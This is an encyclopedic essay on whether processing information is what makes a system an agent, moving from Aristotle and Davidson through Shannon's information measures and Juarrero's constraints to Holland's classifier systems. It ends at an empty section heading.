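# Agency as information processing: whether handling information is what makes a system an agent

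## What "agent" and "information" mean

In philosophy, an agent is a being that can act, and agency is the exercise of that ability. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) and complex-systems theory apply the word "agent" more widely, to robots, programs, cells and whole firms. On one common view, the information-processing definition of agency, all of these are agents because they take in information, process it and use it. This definition is hard to assess because both of its main terms have more than one meaning. People spoke of agents for centuries before anyone built a computer, and in the 1940s "information" acquired a technical sense that leaves out most of what the word ordinarily conveys.

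### Three uses of "agent"

The oldest use of "agent" belongs to a theory of explanation. In *Physics*, Aristotle held that people know a thing only when they have grasped why it is so, and that "why?" has four kinds of answer. To explain a bronze statue, one can cite the bronze, the shape, the end that each step of the work serves, or the source of the change. Aristotle's examples of a source of change are the father of a child, the man who gave advice, and in general whatever makes something. Later writers call this the efficient cause, which brings about a change by acting, as a sculptor makes a statue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle on Causality* points out that Aristotle's most accurate answer for the statue is the art of bronze-casting, which the sculptor has mastered, rather than the sculptor with her particular wishes and beliefs. Efficient causation therefore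 need not be psychological, even when a person makes something.

Thomas Aquinas used the word "agent" for this idea, writing of the "efficient, moving, or agent cause" in the chapter printed as aquinas.cc's *The four causes*. He counts natural things as agents alongside people. Fire, for example, is an efficient cause when it generates more fire. He holds that every agent tends towards some end, but that an agent need not know its end or deliberate about it. A natural agent "intends" an end only in the sense that it has a natural inclination to it. English adopted this broad sense of "agent". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency*, the earliest use recorded in the Oxford English Dictionary is from an alchemical treatise of 1471, where an agent is a force that can act on matter. In this sense almost everything is an agent, since almost everything brings about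 changes in something else.

Twentieth-century philosophers of action had a much narrower idea of agency. Elizabeth Anscombe, whose *Intention* appeared in 1957, held that intentional actions are those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. The answer gives the person's reason for acting, as New World Encyclopedia's *Action (philosophy)* explains. The question does not apply to fire, which has no reasons. Donald Davidson agreed that action rests on intention, and both held that one event may be intentional under one description and not under another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* gives the example of someone who turns on a light and, without meaning to, alerts a burglar. Alerting the burglar is still something she does, because the same event was intentional under the description "turning on the light".

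Davidson added a causal claim, which became the standard theory. A movement is an intentional action if the right mental states (in his early work, a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it) cause it in the right way. He showed why the last condition is needed with the example of a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and knows he could do this by loosening his grip. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief have caused the movement that would satisfy the desire, but he has not acted. Philosophers still disagree about how to exclude such cases. Any account of agency in terms of information faces a similar problem, because a signal can also cause the appropriate movement in the wrong way.

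AI researchers had the different problem of distinguishing an agent from an ordinary program. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, collected the definitions then in use. The best known came from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook, which defines an agent as anything that can be regarded as sensing its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. Franklin and Graesser pointed out that this excludes very little, because every program is an agent if its environment is defined as whatever supplies its input and receives its output. Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab gave a stricter definition, in which autonomous agents inhabit a complex, changing environment, sense and act in it on their own, and thereby achieve goals they were designed for. Even so, Franklin and Graesser were unsure whether her definition excludes a payroll program.

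Franklin and Graesser define an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it, and acts on it over time in pursuit of its own agenda, so that its actions affect what it senses later. A payroll program that reads the hours worked and prints the pay fails this definition because its output does not normally change what it reads next and because it does nothing between runs. A spell checker run on a finished document fails for the same reasons, but one that corrects text as it is typed might pass. Whether a system is an agent also depends on its environment, so a robot whose only sensors are cameras is not an agent in a dark room. The agenda may come from evolution or from a designer. Franklin and Graesser accepted that a thermostat and a bacterium both qualify, and they thought the class was too large to be of much use unless it was subdivided.

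This would perhaps not have troubled Russell and Norvig, who offered the notion of an agent as a tool for analysing systems and did not expect it to divide the world into agents and everything else. Many philosophers do expect that, or something close to it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most defenders of the standard theory think that a system has beliefs and desires only if it really contains internal states with the right content. Daniel Dennett took the opposite view, that it is appropriate to ascribe beliefs and desires to a system whenever doing so yields successful predictions. When an engineer calls a program an agent and a philosopher objects, they may disagree about the program, or only about what sort of claim the engineer has made.

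The sculptor is an agent in all three senses because she makes the statue, intends to make it, and watches the bronze as she works. Fire, by contrast, is an agent only in Aquinas's sense. The payroll program is the efficient cause of the payslips but is not an agent in Franklin and Graesser's sense. A bacterium is an agent in their sense, but as far as anyone can tell, it does not act for reasons.

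### Entropy, mutual information and transfer entropy

The technical notion of information comes from Claude Shannon's theory of communication, which deals with how accurately a signal can travel from one place to another. The theory measures uncertainty, and how far one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Warren Weaver warns in *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver’s Introduction* that information in this sense "must not be confused with meaning", because a meaningful message and a string of nonsense can contain exactly the same amount of information.

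Its basic quantity is entropy. If a variable X takes each of its states x with probability p(x), its entropy is

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\,\log_2 p(x)$$

and the unit is the bit. Schreiber (2000), in *Measuring Information Transfer*, glosses it as the average number of bits one needs to encode a draw of the variable in the most economical way. Suppose that food lies in one of two places, left or right, with equal probability. The entropy of its location is 1 bit, which one yes-or-no question resolves. If the food lies on the left nine times out of ten there is less to find out, and the entropy drops to about 0.47 bits.

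Now add a system with internal states of its own. Mutual information is how far knowing the state of one system reduces uncertainty about the other:

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)} = H(X) + H(Y) - H(X,Y)$$

Here p(x,y) is the probability that the two are in states x and y together. The fraction compares that with its value if the two were independent. For example, a system might have a "left" state and a "right" state, with food equally likely to be in either place.

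- If the system's state always matches the food's location, each of the two matching pairs has probability 0.5 where independence would give 0.25. The logarithm of 2 is 1, so the mutual information is 1 bit.
- If the state has no connection with the food, all four pairs have probability 0.25, every logarithm is zero, and so is the mutual information.
- If the state comes from a sensor that is right 90% of the time, the matching pairs have probability 0.45 each and the mismatched pairs 0.05 each. The sum is 0.9 × log₂(1.8) + 0.1 × log₂(0.2), or about 0.53 bits.

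A sensor that is right nine times in ten delivers only about half of the available information, because after reading it one still faces 90-to-10 odds, which leave 0.47 bits of the original 1 bit of uncertainty. A sensor that is always wrong delivers the full bit, since its reading settles where the food is just as firmly as one that is always right. Mutual information measures only how reliably two things go together. Researchers often call this syntactic information, to distinguish it from semantic information, which Artemy Kolchinsky and David Wolpert define as the part that a system needs to go on existing.

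Mutual information is also symmetric. The food's location carries as much information about the system as the system's state carries about the food, so the measure alone cannot show which of them is sensing the other. *Local information transfer as a spatiotemporal filter for complex systems* (2008) describes mutual information as something of a de facto measure of information transfer in complex systems, but accepts Schreiber's criticism that it measures what two elements statically share. Comparing one system's current state with the other's state a moment earlier helps somewhat, but the two can still match because they share a history or respond to the same outside signal.

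Schreiber's remedy was transfer entropy: how much the present state of one system helps to predict the next state of another, beyond what the other's own present state tells. *Applications of Entropy in Data Analysis and Machine Learning* (2025) gives the simplest form:

$$T_{Y \to X} = H(X_{t+1} \mid X_t) - H(X_{t+1} \mid X_t, Y_t)$$

The bar means "given", so the first term is the uncertainty about X's next state if we know only X's present state, and the second is the uncertainty that remains if we also know Y's. Schreiber's general version also uses earlier states. Swapping X and Y usually changes the result, so the measure has a direction.

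The food example shows how transfer entropy and mutual information differ once the food moves. If a coin toss places the food each round, and the system's next state copies the food's present location with 90% accuracy, transfer entropy is 0.53 bits per round from food to system and zero from system to food. The mutual information between the two at any single moment is also zero, because the system always lags one toss behind. If instead the food switches sides every round, and the system switches in step with it but is driven by its own clock, their mutual information is 1 bit. Transfer entropy is then zero in both directions, because each one's present state already determines its next state and the other's state adds no information.

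Schreiber found both patterns in simulations of long chains of simple equations, where each link influenced only the next. In one chain, transfer entropy was positive in the direction of influence and indistinguishable from zero in the other, while time-delayed mutual information detected nothing in either direction. In another, at a coupling strength where the whole chain fell into a repeating two-step pattern, mutual information was 1 bit although no information was passing between the links.

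Schreiber's real-world example is less clear-cut. In recordings of a sleeping patient with apnoea, transfer entropy was stronger from heart rate to breathing than the other way, over a considerable range of measurement scales. Schreiber conceded that a common trigger might be driving both. Researchers can correct for a common cause they know about and have measured by conditioning on it. They can't rule out an unknown one this way, so a positive transfer entropy is evidence of influence but not proof.

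Proof that a system and its environment influence each other would not prove that the system is an agent. Two pendulum clocks on the same wall, each jostled a little by noise, would presumably show information transfer in both directions, but neither clock is an agent. Franklin and Graesser's definition, which requires an agent to sense its environment and act on it, should therefore not be read as requiring only two-way transfer.

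### What counts as processing

"Processing information" is looser than any of these measures, and people use the phrase for at least three things.

The weakest sense of handling information is *being correlated with something*. Animals trample the grass where they feed, so a patch of trampled grass may carry a full bit about which of two places holds the food. It would be strange to say the grass processes this bit, though writers who find information everywhere in nature sometimes come close to saying so.

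A more demanding sense is *transforming a signal*, which means taking in one pattern and producing another that depends on it in a regular way. The payroll program does this, and so does a camera that compresses its pictures into files nobody opens. Transformation matters even where it adds no information. A system that walks wherever the always-wrong sensor points will never eat. If an inverter between the sensor and the legs swaps "left" and "right", the system will always eat, although the signal carries 1 bit about the food both before and after the inverter. No processing of the sensor's output alone could raise that figure, but processing can put the information into a form that the legs can use.

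The strongest sense is *using a signal to guide action*. A system that goes where the 90% sensor points finds the food nine times in ten. If the sensor is disconnected from the legs and the system moves at random, it finds the food only half the time, though the sensor still carries 0.53 bits. The mutual information between sensor and food is the same in both systems, so telling them apart requires looking at how the signal affects action, and ideally interfering with the signal and watching what changes.

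### Three strengths of the thesis

The claim that agency is a matter of information processing can mean that processing is *necessary* for agency, that it is *sufficient*, or that it is the *defining feature*, so that being an agent consists in processing information. A single agent that processes no information would refute the first claim, and a single information processor that isn't an agent would refute the second. The third claim requires the first two to be true, but it doesn't follow from them. Every animal with a heart may also have kidneys, but having a heart does not consist in having kidneys. Similarly, all and only agents could process information while something else makes them agents, such as having goals, which happens to bring information processing with it.

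Whether the claim holds can depend on how strong it is, and it also depends on what "agent" and "processing" mean. If an agent is any efficient cause, processing information isn't necessary for agency, because fire burns wood without using any signal to guide what it does. Fire does correlate with ash, so the claim could be kept by counting correlation as information processing, but then it would mean little more than that causes have effects.

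The claim that agency requires handling information looks much stronger for intentional agents. On Davidson's account, a person acts on a belief about how to get what she wants, and that belief seems to contribute information that guides her action. Philosophers such as Carl Ginet and Timothy O'Connor would disagree, because they hold that an agent can start an action spontaneously, for no reason and with no prior intention, and that this power is the source of agency. If they are right, information may guide much of what agents do without being what makes them agents. It is doubtful that handling information is enough for agency even on Davidson's account, which requires a desire as well as a belief, since knowing where the food is gives a system no reason to go there unless it wants to eat.

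Information processing is necessary for agency as AI researchers define it, almost by stipulation, since their definition includes sensing. Whether it is also sufficient depends on what counts as processing. If transforming a signal is enough, the payroll program is a counterexample. If the signal must guide actions that affect later signals, that program no longer qualifies as processing information, and the information-processing definition comes close to Franklin and Graesser's. It still lacks their requirement that an agent pursue "its own agenda". Entropy, mutual information and transfer entropy don't specify what an agenda is, or what would make it the system's own rather than its designer's. A defender of the definition has to show either that some further fact about information does specify this, or that a system can be an agent without its own agenda.

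## From efficient cause to information flow

The causal theory of action holds that an agent's reasons are the efficient causes of what she does. Davidson's climber is a well-known problem for the theory, because his desire to drop his partner unnerves him and so causes him to loosen his grip, yet he doesn't loosen it intentionally. Problems like this led some theorists to describe action as a flow of information from intention to behaviour, though it isn't obvious that this lets them do without efficient causes.

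### Reasons as causes

When Davidson set out the theory in 1963, his opponents held that giving someone's reason for an action makes the action intelligible without naming its cause. A. I. Melden argued that a reason could not be a cause, because causes must be logically independent of their effects and nobody signals a turn intentionally without wanting or intending to signal one. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* explains, Davidson replied that two events can be independent even if their descriptions are logically connected. For example, a burn counts as a sunburn only if the sun caused it, yet the burn and the exposure are separate events.

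Davidson also gave an argument for the view that reasons are causes. Suppose Larry goes to Gus the barber because he wants a haircut. He also wants a bottle of cream soda and believes he could get one at Gus's. Either desire, with the matching belief, would make sense of the trip, but only the first is his reason for going. Davidson thought the difference had to be causal, because the desire for a haircut brought Larry to the shop and the desire for soda did not. Philosophers who deny that reasons are causes have to explain the difference another way. Some appeal to what Larry would have done in other circumstances, such as going even if Gus had no soda, and ground this in the goal-directed structure of action.

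However, a belief and a desire may not be enough to produce an action. Michael Bratman pointed out that someone who wants clean teeth and believes she needs a dentist to get them won't go until she forms an intention to go. Many causal theorists therefore place an intention between the reasons and the movement. The climber remains a problem, because he might form the intention to let go and be so unnerved by it that his hand slips before he acts.

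Philosophers call the climber's case a deviant causal chain. According to Brewer, the problem is that the climber's reasons for loosening his grip cause it to loosen, but not because they are reasons for doing so. A chain can also deviate after the person has acted. In another of Davidson's examples, a man shoots at his enemy and misses badly, but the shot starts a stampede of wild pigs that kills the enemy. Here the shooting is an action, and the usual response is that the killing was not intentional because it did not follow the man's plan. For the climber's case, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports several proposals but no standard solution.

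One proposal requires the intention to be the immediate cause of the movement. Christopher Peacocke and John Bishop require the movement to be sensitive to the agent's thoughts, so that if the thoughts had been different, the movement would have differed to match. The climber's hands fail this test because they would have slackened in the same way if the rope had been stickier, or if he had noticed a safety latch at his hips. Harry Frankfurt thought it a mistake to concentrate on what comes before the movement, because in an action something guides the movement as it happens.

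### Juarrero against the collision model

In *Dynamics in Action*, a condensed version of her book of the same title, Juarrero (2000) blames the trouble on the notion of cause that philosophers of action took for granted. They kept Aristotle's principle that nothing moves itself, so the cause of an action must be something other than the action. They also adopted the Newtonian picture of one thing causing another to move, as a cue drives a billiard ball. On this view, an intention is an event that precedes the action, pushes the body into motion and then ends.

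Juarrero argues that actions don't fit this picture because an intention continues to guide a movement after it begins. Someone carrying a full cup across a room keeps correcting its tilt, which a push at the start could not do. She also objects that an intention's effect should depend on its content, meaning what it is an intention to do, whereas a struck ball's motion depends on the force that hit it. In a 2002 review of *Dynamics in Action*, Collier adds that if every cause is a collision, we can trace the collisions inside a person back to earlier ones outside her, and then no action originates with the agent.

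This is a good argument against modelling all causes on colliding billiard balls, but a weaker one against efficient causes in general. Aristotle's best answer for the efficient cause of a statue was the art of bronze-casting, which does not collide with anything and operates for as long as the sculptor works. Many ordinary physical causes also persist, such as a rope holding up a climber. Frankfurt had already asked for a cause that guides the movement throughout, and causal theorists can accept his point without mentioning information. If information adds anything, it must be by explaining how the content of an intention affects the movement.

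### Noise, equivocation and the climber

Juarrero's account draws on Fred Dretske, who applied Shannon's theory to knowledge in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). In one of Dretske's examples, eight employees have to choose one of themselves for an unpleasant job and send the boss a note with the name. If all eight are equally likely to be chosen, choosing Herman reduces eight possibilities to one, which generates 3 bits of information.

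Now suppose the employees have agreed to write "Herman" even if the choice falls on a certain colleague who has been ill. When the note names Herman, the boss faces two equally likely candidates, or 1 bit of uncertainty. This happens a quarter of the time, so on average 0.25 bits get lost. Information that the source generates but the receiver does not get is *equivocation*. Suppose also that the writer tosses a coin to choose between blue and black ink. The colour adds 1 bit to what arrives, but it has nothing to do with who was chosen. That is *noise*. With S for the source and R for what the receiver gets, the relation is

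$$I(S;R) = H(S) - H(S \mid R) = H(R) - H(R \mid S)$$

where H(S|R) is the equivocation and H(R|S) the noise. In the example, 2.75 bits get through: 3 minus 0.25 on the sender's side, or 3.75 minus 1 on the receiver's.

In Juarrero's account, the intention is the source and the behaviour is the receiver. Forming an intention reduces the possibilities, and the information this generates must flow without interruption into what the body does. Equivocation is the part of the intention that doesn't reach the behaviour. Noise is anything in the behaviour that didn't come from the intention, such as a tremor in a wave of the hand. Behaviour is an action if and only if it flows unequivocally from a mental structure "in virtue of its meaningful content".

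Davidson's climber fails this test because he never chose to let go, so his hands had no selection to transmit. In the variant where he forms the intention first, panic interrupts the flow, and his grip loosens because of his nerves rather than his intention. Juarrero concludes that her approach can resolve or avoid the problem of wayward chains.

Counting bits is not enough to give this result. Suppose the climber is equally likely to form the intention to hold on or the intention to let go, that the intention to let go always unnerves him into letting go, and that nothing else makes him let go. His grip then carries one full bit about which intention he formed, with no noise or equivocation, but his letting go is still not an action.

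The result changes if he has four equally likely intentions: to hold on, to release the rope with his left hand, to release it with his right, or to pay it out slowly. Panic produces the same slack grip in the last three cases, so only 0.81 of the 2 bits reach his hands, and the other 1.19 are equivocation. This finer test works much like Peacocke and Bishop's sensitivity condition, and it gives the right answer. But the panic is the same in both calculations. They differ only in the list of alternatives, and the mathematics doesn't determine which list to use.

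The words "in virtue of its meaningful content" are needed because a signal can carry information and have effects without having those effects because of the information. Dretske illustrates this in *Explaining Behavior* (1988) with a soprano whose high note shatters a glass. The words she is singing may mean something, but the glass would have shattered whatever they meant. Similarly, the climber's intention to let go affects his grip, but not because of its content, which is Brewer's diagnosis in other terms.

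### From information to constraints

Juarrero acknowledged that information theory cannot account for the set of alternatives from which an agent selects, describe how people settle on one, or handle meaning. The last gap is serious because her definition of action relies on meaningful content to separate actions from accidents.

Juarrero looked for the missing pieces in complex adaptive systems, which consist of many interacting parts and change their behaviour with experience. John Holland used "agent" for the parts of such systems, but Juarrero treats a human agent as a whole system. Her main concept is the *constraint*, which makes some outcomes more probable than others. Some constraints are context-free. In English, for example, some letters are more common than others. Other constraints are context-sensitive, such as the one that makes an "a" very unlikely after "-tio" near the end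 of a noun. Such constraints limit each letter, but they also make words possible, so twenty-six letters can form far more messages than twenty-six separate grunts could.

Juarrero finds the same double effect in nature, where parts can form a whole that then constrains them. Water heated from below can organise itself into hexagonal cells of circulating liquid, and each molecule's movement then depends on the pattern around it. Slime-mould amoebas that live separately can combine into a slug, which can do things no single amoeba can.

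On this view, an intention is a constraint on lower-level processes. Once someone intends to greet a friend, she is more likely to wave or say "Hi!" and less likely to turn away, and the constraint lasts until the greeting is over. Her history and surroundings affect which alternatives her present organisation leaves open. She settles on one as her state moves towards an attractor, a pattern of behaviour that a system tends to fall into. Meaning is supposed to lie in the organisation itself. Juarrero calls attractors "causal—but not efficiently causal", because they shape behaviour without pushing anything.

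Mario Bunge had already objected to causation of this kind. He held that a level of organisation is a set, and so a concept, and that concepts do not act on things. Juarrero replies that he begs the question by assuming that every cause must push. This may be right, but it shows only that top-down causation isn't excluded from the start. Jaegwon Kim asked why the underlying conditions cannot cause everything that people attribute to what emerges from them. Each molecule in the heated water moves under the forces on it, and Juarrero agrees that the hexagon exerts no additional force. The dispute is then partly over whether a pattern that makes outcomes more or less likely counts as a cause.

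A more practical difficulty is that constraints are everywhere. Juarrero accepts that hurricanes, as self-organising structures, are goal-directed in a limited sense, so she reserves action for systems whose dynamics involve consciousness and meaning. But constraints were supposed to explain meaning, among other things. Her evidence that a system's organisation can embody meaning comes from artificial neural networks and, as she describes it, is suggestive at best. Collier thought the basic idea promising but found some of the details vague or unlikely.

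### Agent causation in biology

Collier also asked why the chain of information should begin in the agent and not in her environment. Juarrero's answer, as he reads it, is that self-organising processes in the brain create new meaningful information. *The structure of intentional action* (Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts, 2026) expresses five features in information-theoretic terms: endogeny (origin), conflict level, cognitive control, memory and pattern complexity. If all five are needed, whether an action is intentional depends only partly on how faithfully the intention reaches behaviour.

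Other philosophers answer Collier's question by making the agent herself a cause. Timothy O'Connor's *Agent causation* treats this as a distinct kind of causation, alongside causation by events. Defenders of agent causation object that the standard theory leaves out the agent, because beliefs and desires produce the movement and she is merely where this happens. Critics find the alternative mysterious because it seems to give a whole person powers beyond those of her parts.

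Potter and Mitchell (2022), in *Naturalising Agent Causation*, try to remove the mystery with biology. They identify three threats to the idea that an organism causes anything as a whole. The physics of its smallest constituents might do all the work, as Kim's question suggests. Some part of it, such as a belief or a group of neurons, might be the real cause. Or the environment might simply push it around. They propose eight criteria that would together meet these threats:

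- Thermodynamic autonomy: a physical boundary separates the system from its surroundings, and it stays out of equilibrium with them.
- Persistence: the system lasts through time, which a living thing does by constantly rebuilding its own organisation.
- Endogenous activity: some of what the system does starts from within.
- Holistic integration: its parts depend on one another too closely for any subset to count as the sole cause of its behaviour.
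- Low-level indeterminacy: the state of its smallest constituents does not completely fix what happens next.
- Multiple realisability: different arrangements of its constituents can amount to the same state of the whole.
- Historicity: its behaviour depends on its past as well as on its present state.
- Agent-level normativity: outcomes can be better or worse for the system itself.

Potter and Mitchell regard every item as necessary and as a matter of degree, though they do not claim that the list is final.

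Information becomes relevant once a system has a boundary. When a certain chemical binds to the outer end of a receptor molecule that spans a cell's membrane, the whole molecule changes shape, which alters what goes on inside the cell. Potter and Mitchell say that no matter or energy crosses the membrane, only a signal that the chemical is present, and they call this informational causation. That overstates the contrast with ordinary physical causation, because the binding releases energy and the change of shape is a physical event. But they are right that the effect depends heavily on the cell. The same chemical could trigger a different response in a cell with different internal connections, or in the same cell at another time.

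As evidence of activity that starts within an organism, Potter and Mitchell cite the circuits in animal nervous systems that generate rhythms for walking, swimming and flying without rhythmic input. In human brain scans, task-specific activity typically amounts to only 1–2% of the background activity in the relevant areas. These findings count against the idea that organisms merely respond to stimuli, but they don't establish control. A wound clock also runs from within, so Potter and Mitchell need the other criteria to exclude it.

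Low-level indeterminacy is probably the most contestable item. If it is necessary, whether a cat is an agent depends on whether physics is deterministic, which seems odd. But agency may not require it. Himmelreich, in *The Disappearing Agent as an Exclusion Problem*, compares the agent-causalists' complaint with Kim's worry, and suggests that philosophers have neglected responses to the complaint that they take seriously as responses to Kim. One is to deny that a sufficient cause at one level excludes a cause at another. If that is right, the cat and its neurons could both cause the pounce, whether or not physics is deterministic.

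Potter and Mitchell's eight criteria don't solve the problem of the climber, because he still meets them as well as anyone does when his grip fails. The criteria identify which systems can act, while Juarrero's test is meant to identify which of a system's movements are actions. An account of agency needs to do both.

### Whether information replaces causation

Dretske argued for distinguishing information from causation. Two television sets tuned to the same broadcast carry information about each other, though neither affects the other. Causes can also operate without carrying information. If employees chose someone but always wrote "Herman" in their note to the boss, making the choice would still cause them to send the note, but the boss could not learn from it whom they had chosen.

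For a movement to be an action, the intention must cause it as well as match it. Suppose a machine repeatedly implants in a woman the intention to raise her arm and at the same moment lifts the arm for her. The movement matches the intention every time, with no noise or equivocation, but she has not raised her arm, because her intention did not cause the movement. Juarrero's flow from intention to behaviour therefore has to be causal. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's semantic information also has to be causal, since they define it by scrambling a system's correlations with its environment and seeing whether the system still survives.

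Information can help specify which causal arrangements count as agency, but it cannot replace causation. An arrangement is a much better candidate if behaviour varies with the content of a state, across a reasonably rich set of alternatives and throughout the action, than if any alarming thought has the same effect. An efficient cause can meet these conditions if it is more than a single push.

In *Explaining Behavior*, Dretske proposed a way for information to explain the causal arrangement itself. The metal strip in a thermostat bends as the room cools and closes a switch that turns on the furnace. The bending causes the furnace to start, but an engineer connected the strip to the switch because its bending indicates the temperature. In an animal, learning can make this kind of connection. If a bird gets sick after eating a certain kind of butterfly, an internal state that indicates such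 butterflies can come to control whether it pecks, and it gains that control because of what it indicates. The state's content therefore helps explain the bird's behavior, whereas the meaning of the soprano's words doesn't help explain why the glass shatters. The bird also differs from the thermostat because its own experience made the connection, while the thermostat's connection was made for someone else's purposes.

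## Agents in complex adaptive systems

John Holland, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, designed a program as a general model of an agent in a complex adaptive system. In *Studying Complex Adaptive Systems* (Holland, 2006), he gives markets, ecosystems and the immune system as examples of such systems and calls their parts agents. Signals in his program gain control over behaviour through experience, much as they do in Dretske's bird, and every step can be inspected. The program is a good test of the information-processing definition because nearly everything it does consists of receiving, matching and sending messages.

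### Detectors, rules and effectors

Holland called the program a classifier system. Its detectors turn facts about the environment into messages. In the simplest version, all messages are strings of 1s and 0s of the same length. For example, a simulated frog might have three detectors, which register whether an object is moving, whether it is small and whether it is near. A small moving object in the distance produces the message 110.

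Messages go onto a shared list, which is the agent's internal state. The agent also has a set of if-then rules, called classifiers. If the list contains messages that match a rule's conditions, the rule can post a new message. A condition may contain the symbol #, which matches either 1 or 0. For example, 11# matches any small moving object, near or far, and 1## matches anything that moves. Effectors respond to certain messages by acting on the environment, perhaps by making the frog jump. Every message disappears after one step unless a rule posts it again.

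Often several rules match at once. More than one of them can post a message, which lets the agent combine rules in a situation it has never met, but they have to compete for the right to do so. Each rule has a strength, a number that reflects how much it has contributed to the agent's success so far. Holland (1985), in *Properties of the Bucket Brigade Algorithm*, gives the bid of a rule C at time t as

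$$b(C,t) = c\,r(C)\,s(C,t)$$

where s is the rule's strength, r is its specificity (the number of positions in its condition without a #) and c is a constant well below 1, such as 1/8. The highest bidders win.

A specific rule therefore bids more than a general rule of the same strength. Suppose the frog has a general rule for fleeing from anything that moves (1##) and a specific one for approaching anything that is moving, small and near (111). When a fly comes close, both rules match, but the specific rule bids three times as much and wins. A winning rule loses the strength it bid, so the specific rule also keeps the general one from losing strength on a mistake. The two can survive together, in what Holland calls a default hierarchy.

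The agent also has reservoirs, which stand for needs such as food and shelter. They drain at a steady rate, and the agent fills them by doing the right thing in the right place. When a reservoir is nearly empty, a message reporting this keeps appearing on the list. Holland measures performance by how efficiently the agent fills its reservoirs. Franklin and Graesser required an agent to have its own agenda, and the reservoirs provide something like one, although the modeller chooses them.

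### The bucket brigade

When a reward depends on a series of actions, Holland's agent faces the credit assignment problem of working out which actions contributed to it. A chess player has the same problem at the end of a game, when she knows whether she has won but not which of her early moves made the difference. Holland's solution, the bucket brigade, treats each rule as a middleman in a market. A winning rule passes its bid to the rules whose messages it responded to. On the next step, it receives bids from any winning rules that respond to its own message. When a reward arrives from the environment, the rules active at that moment share it.

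Suppose that food lies behind a door and that three rules act in turn. Rule A opens the door, rule B takes the agent through it, and rule C makes the agent eat. Each rule has a strength of 100 and bids 10% of its strength, and eating brings a reward of 50. Rule A responds to a detector, so its payment goes to no other rule. The first pass goes like this:

- A pays 10 and falls to 90.
- B pays 10 to A, so A returns to 100 and B falls to 90.
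- C pays 10 to B, so B returns to 100 and C falls to 90.
- The agent eats, and the reward of 50 raises C to 140.

Only C has gained. On the second pass, C bids 14, so B collects 14 after paying 10 and ends at 104. On the third pass, B bids 10.4, and A, which paid 10, makes its first profit.

| | A (opens door) | B (walks through) | C (eats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| After 1 pass | 100 | 100 | 140 |
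| After 2 passes | 100 | 104 | 176 |
| After 3 passes | 100.4 | 111.2 | 208.4 |
| After 50 passes | about 455 | about 486 | about 498 |

If the passes continue, all three strengths approach 500, where each rule gives up 50 and receives 50. The rule for opening the door ends up with as much credit as the rule for eating, although it never produces food directly. No rule needs a record of the whole sequence, because strength moves only between neighbours.

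The method also weeds out freeloading rules. Suppose another rule posts the message that B responds to but doesn't open the door. B also requires a detector's message that the door is open, so it doesn't act, and the freeloading rule loses the strength it bid and gets nothing back. Ten such losses would cut its strength from 100 to about 35.

Credit moves back only one rule per pass, so a long chain takes many repetitions to learn. Holland's remedy is a rule that stays active throughout an activity, such as going home. Because this rule is still active at the end, it receives a share of the reward. It also responds to the rule that began the activity, so it passes more credit to that rule the next time. *Adaptive Computation*, a survey of Holland's work, treats his learning methods as forerunners of temporal-difference learning, in which a program revises its estimate of how good one situation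 is using its estimate for the next.

Learning from rewards doesn't guarantee the best behaviour. QuantEcon's *Genetic Algorithms and Classifier Systems* describes a simple classifier system, due to Brian Arthur and Carl Simon, that chooses between the two arms of a slot machine. It has one rule for each arm, and each rule has a strength equal to the average payoff from its arm so far. A rule's chance of acting is proportional to its strength. In a simulation where the arms paid 3 and 1 on average, the system settled into choosing the better arm 75% of the time, so it earned about 2.5 per pull when it could have earned 3. The strengths already showed which arm was better, and the system would have earned more with a different way of turning them into choices.

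### New rules from old ones

The bucket brigade can only change the relative strengths of the rules the agent already has. Holland used a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on breeding, to create new ones. It exchanges parts between strong rules. For example, crossing the conditions 10#11 and 1#### after the second position gives 10### and 1##11. The offspring replace weak rules and then compete like any others. Holland thought that generating rules at random would be as hopeless as inserting random instructions into a computer program. Crossing strong rules at least tries new combinations of parts that have already worked.

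Holland describes rules as hypotheses about the environment, which later events confirm or disconfirm. The rule for opening the door gains strength because its condition matches in circumstances where opening the door leads to food, and it would lose strength if it matched mostly in other circumstances. So what the condition indicates helps explain why the rule controls the agent's behaviour, which is close to what Dretske wanted from learning. The designer supplies the detectors, the reservoirs and the system of payments, but doesn't have to decide which situation should lead to which action.

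### Gell-Mann's schema

The physicist Murray Gell-Mann, who co-founded the Santa Fe Institute to study complexity, gave a more abstract account of adaptation in *The Quark and the Jaguar* (1994). In his account, a complex adaptive system takes in data about its environment and its own interactions with it, finds regularities in the data, and compresses them into a *schema* that guides its behavior. Schemata compete, and the results of acting on them affect which ones last.

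Suppose food has switched between left and right every day for a hundred days. Listing its locations takes 100 bits, but the rule "it switches daily", together with the first location, is a much shorter description of the same record. To predict where the food is today, this rule, or schema, must be combined with a known location, such as yesterday's. If the food had failed to switch on a few days for no discoverable reason, the schema would omit those exceptions. This kind of compression can go wrong by treating a coincidence as a regularity, as superstitions do, or by missing a real regularity.

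A schema in Gell-Mann's sense has to guide action and be open to revision in light of the action's results, so compression alone does not make something a schema. A camera exploits regularities when it compresses a picture, but the results of using the file don't change how it compresses the next one.

Gell-Mann distinguished three levels of adaptation. A society facing drought might follow its existing customs for saving water, which is adaptation without any change of schema. It might replace those customs with better ones. Or it might collapse while neighbours with different customs survive, so that the change occurs in the population of societies. Biological evolution works mostly at this last level. Bacteria carry their schema in their genes, and a lineage can become resistant to a drug even if no single bacterium learns anything.

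Gell-Mann and Holland used the term "complex adaptive system" differently. Gell-Mann applied it to any single learner, such as a child acquiring a grammar. Holland would call the child an adaptive agent and reserve "complex adaptive system" for many such agents interacting. But their accounts of the learner are similar. Holland's competing rules play the same role as Gell-Mann's competing schemata, and reward determines which rules prevail.

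### Cells, traders and programs

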